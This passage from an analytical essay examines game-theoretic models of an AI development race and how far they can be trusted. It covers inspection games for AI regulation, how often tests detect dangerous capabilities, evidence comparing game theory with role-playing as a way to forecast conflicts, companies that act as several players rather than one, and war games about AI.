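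The inspection game suggests that vigilant incentives may need an addition. Suppose a careful check costs a private regulator 1, and the regulator loses 40 if the government discovers that it missed a violation. The government discovers half of all misses. If p is the share of firms that cheat, skipping the check costs the regulator 20p on average, so it checks carefully only if more than 5% of firms cheat. This threshold is better than 12.5%, but a regulator that expects every firm to comply still has no reason to check carefully.

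A government could solve this by planting violations itself, with the cooperation of some firms. If 5% of audits contained a planted violation and the regulator faced a penalty of 40 for missing one, the average penalty for skipping a check would be 2. The regulator would then check carefully even if no firm ever cheated, which has the same effect as a commitment to inspect. But the government can plant only violations it already knows how to recognise.

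### Violations that a test cannot recognise

An auditor can check fairly easily whether a firm ran the tests it promised, but judging whether those tests would reveal a dangerous capability is much harder. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the law, not the safety of the model, so a firm could pass with a model whose dangers nobody had detected.

Faulty tests also weaken deterrence. The summary of a book chapter, *Inspector Leadership* (2009), observes that both the inspector and the firm want to avoid false alarms, which a model of pure conflict between them can't represent. Suppose an inspection detects a real violation with probability d and wrongly reports one with probability a. If the inspector commits to a rate q and the fine is 10, the firm complies only if

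10q(d − a) > 4.

With perfect tests, the inspector has to inspect just over 40% of the time to deter cheating. If the test reports problems at 50% of careless firms and 5% of careful ones, the inspector has to inspect about 89% of the time. If it reports problems at only 40% of careless firms, even constant inspection isn't enough. And if it reports problems equally often at careful and careless firms, no fine or inspection rate can deter cheating.

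A firm may not itself know how dangerous its system is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how well repeated testing tracks the danger of AI systems over time. In their model, testing can fail because testers underestimate how dangerous a system is or discover too late that it has crossed a danger threshold. They attribute these failures to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between developers.

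Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a random time between two tests, and each later test has an independent 50% chance of detecting the danger. With one test a year, the average delay before detection is 18 months: six months until the first test, plus a year because one test fails on average before one succeeds. Testing every three months cuts the delay to four and a half months, while raising the detection rate of a yearly test to 75% cuts it only to ten months. But frequent testing helps this much only if the tests are independent. If the testers don't know how to get the model to reveal a capability, they may miss it every time.

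## How well equilibrium models predict real conflicts

No AI race of the kind described above has finished, so nobody can compare these models with the outcome. But researchers can check how well game theory predicts conflicts that have ended, such as strikes, takeovers and border disputes.

### Game theorists, students and role-players

Around the time New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, the company Contact Energy had its executives role-play the managers of rival generators. The executives found the result so implausible that they ignored it and turned to game theory, which one of the company's managers later called "no help at all". He said the role-play had correctly predicted how the market would behave.

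*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compares three ways of forecasting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Each forecaster read a description of a conflict, often with the names disguised, and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. A second group, mostly students, made the same forecasts using only their own judgment. A third group, also mostly students, played the people in the dispute and negotiated for up to about an hour, and their decision counted as their forecast. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time.

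The game theorists beat the unaided judges mainly because of one case, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products. They were right 84% of the time in that case and the unaided judges 34%. But the board faced no opponent across the table. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left this case out and found that the game theorists did no better than chance. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, not the Armstrong of the 2013 race model.)

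Some critics suspected that Green had picked conflicts unsuited to game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore dropped the drug company conflict and added three of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. The table shows how often each group's forecasts were right.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
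|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance distribution | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
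| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

People didn't expect this result. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the results, the median guesses were 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-players. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right somewhat more often than those with more experience.

Of the eight conflicts, the dispute between Iraq and Syria most resembles a confrontation over AI. In 1975 both countries massed troops after Syria began filling a dam on the Euphrates, and six of the eight game theorists correctly forecast that Syria would release more water. That is their best result, but it is a single case, and half of the unaided judges were also right.

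The main weakness of these studies is that they tested game theorists rather than game theory itself. Participants in the first study spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. Five economics students rated how far the explanation for each forecast applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of the theory were right 48% of the time, against 33% for the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Wright, another commentator, argued that game theory is poorly suited to one-off conflicts and does better with markets and abstract laboratory games. Bolton objected that designing a good role-play requires game theory. Both arguments appear in *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of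 Wright's article.

Armstrong thinks the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and knew that Green would publish their names. But Armstrong had promoted role-playing for years and supplied much of the data, and he calls for a replication by someone who expects game theory to outperform role-playing. Until then, the studies are a good reason to distrust a game theorist's quick judgment about a conflict, but they are much weaker evidence about a model whose payoffs someone has carefully measured.

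Role-playing may be particularly useful for revealing risks. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a publisher and the institute that owned a journal. Unaided judges put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while 42% of role-plays ended in cancellation. The parties did cancel the contract, at a substantial loss to both.

### A model with a claimed record of 90%

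Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, uses formal models to forecast. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on AGI discussed earlier, is a different person.) For each person or group with a stake in a decision, experts estimate numbers for its position on a scale of possible outcomes, its influence, and how much it cares about the issue. His original model then takes these players in pairs, and one challenges the other if it expects to gain more by doing so than by leaving the other alone, given the support each can expect from everyone else.

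Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, reports that evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, found this model accurate about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. Feder says in an article published by the Hoover Institution that the CIA tested forecasts made before the events. But Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the meaning of the 90% is unclear, because most of the assessments include no explanation of how accuracy was measured. In Feder's 1995 evaluation, the experts who supplied the model's inputs also predicted the right direction about 90% of the time, but the model predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, twice as often as they did.

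Beating the experts doesn't show that the game theory was responsible. Suppose three governments are negotiating limits on AI training, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a ban). Their positions are 20, 60 and 90, and multiplying each one's influence by how much it cares gives weights of 72, 30 and 28. The weighted average of their positions is

(20 × 72 + 60 × 30 + 90 × 28) / 130 ≈ 44.

This forecast uses the same expert estimates but assumes nothing about threats or strategy. When Christopher Achen applied such an average to European Union decisions, it did as well as or better than the more complex models in the comparison. Part of the 90% could therefore come from combining the experts' estimates systematically, which a simple formula also does.

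Bueno de Mesquita replies that he built his model for disputes in which players can coerce each other, whereas EU governments mostly cooperate. His newer model, in which players are unsure whether others are hawks or doves and whether they would retaliate, beat its competitors in most tests on the same EU data. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he also cites published comparisons on the Northern Ireland peace agreement and the lead-up to the 1991 Gulf War, and admits that a newer rival model may do better on the EU. A dispute between the United States and China over AI would involve plenty of coercion, so his model might suit it. But the largest open comparison uses EU data, and much of the evidence on coercive disputes comes from evaluations with unclear scoring.

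Outsiders have also struggled to check the method. Scholz, Calbert and Smith set out to reconstruct it in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* because they could find no clear description of it in the open literature.

### How many steps ahead people reason

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how badly political experts forecast, used a newspaper contest to criticise game theory. The *Financial Times* asked its readers to choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, since at any higher average it pays to go lower. The readers' average was just under 19, so the winning number was 13. (Tetlock, as quoted in *Judging Judgment*, gives the answer as about 18, which is close to the average and not to two-thirds of it.)

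Level-k models describe what such players do. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and, in this game, chooses at random, so level-0 choices average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and chooses 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 rivals and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. In experiments, most people behave as if they stop after one or two steps.

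Bueno de Mesquita defends game theory by pointing out that the readers wanted to win a trip, not to name the equilibrium. If everyone chose 0, each would have only a tiny chance of the prize, so a clever reader might choose a higher number to stand out. This argument fails if the others do choose 0. With 1,000 entrants, one person choosing 10 raises the average to only 0.01, so 0 still wins. Choosing a higher number makes sense only for a reader who expects others to do the same, which is the level-k explanation.

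In an AI race, players who stop reasoning after a few steps could be either safer or more reckless than equilibrium predicts. The table gives the probability of disaster in the 2013 race model when both teams reason the same number of steps. The two teams don't know their capabilities, and enmity and the capability range are both set to 1. In one column, a team that reasons zero steps (level 0) takes every precaution, and in the other it takes none.

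| Steps of reasoning | Level 0 is fully safe | Level 0 takes no precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 67% |
| 2 | 30% | 56% |
| 3 | 38% | 52% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% |

A level-k model therefore still needs an assumption. It replaces the assumption that everyone reasons to the end with a guess about what an unreflective developer would do. After two steps of reasoning, the risk is 30% or 56%, depending on that guess.

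Repetition brings people closer to equilibrium. In the 1990s, Rosemarie Nagel had groups play the guessing game four times and told them the result after each round. Their guesses fell towards 0. They could do this without long chains of reasoning, because they saw after each round that they had guessed too high.

In a 2007 paper, Erev, Roth and colleagues measure how useful a theory is as an approximation. They argue that asking whether it is ever wrong is too easy a test, since one well-chosen game can refute it. Their measure is the number of observations of real play needed to predict as well as the theory does. Suppose that players take risks half the time. A model that is wrong by 25 percentage points then predicts as well as four observed choices, and one that is wrong by 10 points predicts as well as 25. By this standard, even a rough model can help when nobody has any observations,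 as with the last stage of an AI race, although nobody can then tell how rough the model is.

Airport police and park rangers make similar decisions every week, so they can learn from the results. AI developers also repeat some choices, such as when to release a model, and can learn how rivals respond. But the most important decision in the race models comes only once, and it involves stronger systems and perhaps different leaders than any earlier decision.

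Companies may even learn the wrong lesson from ordinary releases. If cutting a test short carries a 1% chance of a serious accident each time, a company that does it 35 times has a 70% chance of seeing no accident. Experiments by Erev and others show that people who learn about risks from experience, instead of reading the odds, tend to give rare events too little weight. Feedback could then lead companies to take more risks without moving them closer to the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include disaster.

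### When a firm or a state is not one player

Most of the models above assign each company or country a single set of payoffs. But a group may not have one, even if every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equally powerful factions in an AI company rank its options as follows.

| Faction | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Pause | Pace | Race |
| Managers | Pace | Race | Pause |
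| Investors | Race | Pause | Pace |

The investors rank pacing last because they think it spends money without winning the race. By two votes to one, the company prefers pausing to pacing, pacing to racing, and racing to pausing. No set of payoffs can represent this cycle. The company's decision depends on who sets the order of the votes. It races if it first votes on pausing or pacing and then on the winner or racing, but it pauses if it first votes on pacing or racing and then on the winner or pausing.

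OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much it can matter who holds power inside a company. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the formal power to stop the company whenever they judged the danger too great, but a model that assumed they could do so in practice would have been wrong about OpenAI.

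Employees can also push towards restraint. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. If staff would leave a company that broke a promise to pause, their threat makes the promise more believable, like the bond in the first section. But as the OpenAI case shows, a threat to leave can also prevent a board from slowing down.

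States act through organisations that their leaders don't fully control. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. If President Kennedy had treated the Soviet Union as one player, he would have read this as a deliberate escalation. A government could make a similar mistake in the sabotage game above if a rival's agency or company broke an agreement that the rival government intended to keep.

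Graham Allison's book on the crisis, *Essence of Decision* (1971), made this criticism famous. He compared the usual model of the state as a rational actor with two others, one in which organisations follow routines and one in which officials bargain. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond replied in 1992 that Allison had caricatured the rational-actor model and so dismissed it too early. According to Wikisum's *Bendor and Hammond Rethinking Allison's models*, a set of anonymous reading notes, they also thought his bargaining model was too complex to be useful for anything but history.

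The objection to treating a group as a single player applies to race models too. But splitting each of five companies into three factions gives 15 players, whose payoffs are even harder to observe than those of the companies. The split is worth making only if the factions disagree about something that changes the company's choice. If a company's researchers and investors would both choose to race when a rival races, a model can adequately treat the company as one player for that decision, even if the two groups are otherwise in conflict. Before using a model of pauses or promises, a policymaker should at least find out who in the company could block a pause and who could end one.

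### What war games add

War games can include such internal conflicts because people play the roles. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, teams represent governments and AI companies over several simulated years, and facilitators decide the consequences of their actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, describes what facilitators learned from 43 sessions.

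Racing destabilised the simulated world, as the equilibrium models would suggest, but those models barely cover the other recurring themes. Companies and their own governments wanted different things, the international agreements that players negotiated proved fragile, cybersecurity was critical to who stayed ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a session. Most of the models in earlier sections fix the list of choices in advance, whereas these players could work out the terms of an agreement and then look for ways around it.

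The success of role-playing in Green's studies does not show that it can forecast an AI race. His role-players had a factual description of a real dispute and a list of options that included the true outcome. For a war game about AI, the designers have to invent the technology, the events and much of the setting. If they decide that careless development can cause a catastrophe, some sessions will probably contain one. The players also risk nothing by racing, and many attend because they already take the subject seriously.

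Running more sessions of a war game would give a more precise estimate of how the game tends to end, but would not show how closely the game matches a real conflict. If half of 43 comparable sessions ended in disaster, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, and ten times as many sessions would cut it to about 5. Neither margin includes error from differences between the game and the real world. A war game can still reveal a move that the modeller forgot and can then add to the equations.

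### What a race model is for

Economists disagree about whether it is fair to criticize a model for a poor forecasting record. In *Economic Fables* (2012), the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein compares models to fables. A fable simplifies life to bring out an idea, and its talking animals are no reason to reject it. Rubinstein doubts that game theory offers much direct practical advice and thinks its value lies in clarifying how we reason about strategic situations.

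*Credible Worlds* (Robert Sugden, 2000) gives models a larger role. One of its examples is Schelling's model of segregation, in which households that only mildly prefer neighbours like themselves end up in sharply divided districts. Sugden treats the model as an imaginary city that could have been real. If it is credible enough, we may infer that similar forces could be at work in actual cities, much as we might generalise from one city to another.

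*Economic Models as Analogies* (2014), by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and two co-authors, treats a model as one more case to reason from, alongside historical ones. The user has to judge how similar each case is to the problem at hand. Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003) offers some support for careful reasoning of this kind. Experts who compared a conflict with similar past ones in a structured way forecast correctly 45% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for experts who used no formal method. But those analogies were real conflicts with known outcomes, whereas the outcome of a race model follows from its assumptions.

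Milton Friedman argued the opposite in 1953, that a theory should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Tetlock adds that forecasters should compete openly and give probabilities that observers can score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say that people who disagree about forecasting should be able to agree on fair tests. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that standard for his own models.

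Suppose a government is considering whether to merge five AI developers into two. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, and with enmity and the capability range both set to 1, the merger cuts the risk of disaster from 83% to 67%. On Rubinstein's view, the model might help officials see why the number of rivals could matter, but they couldn't use it to decide whether to approve the merger. On Sugden's view, if real developers resemble the teams in the model, officials could suspect that merging reduces danger. They would have to be less confident once they learned that an equally credible version, in which a few developers are far stronger than the rest, gives a 57% risk for any number of teams.

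Gilboa and his co-authors would have the officials compare both versions with patent races, the race to build the atomic bomb and past mergers, and give the most weight to whichever most resembles the AI industry. Someone who demands calibrated predictions would find that the model has no track record and disregard both percentages. None of the four approaches would justify telling a minister that the merger lowers the risk by 16 points.

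Researchers could test some intermediate predictions of race models before anyone builds AGI, because these predictions concern events that happen often. Modellers could publish probabilities that a rival will delay a release within six months of a competitor's pause, that a company will weaken its safety policy after losing its lead, or that a new entrant will shorten testing times across the industry. They could then compare their accuracy with that of ordinary forecasters and of a simple rule such as "nothing changes". Accurate predictions would support the models' account of how companies compete, but not their estimates of the size of a disaster that has never happened.
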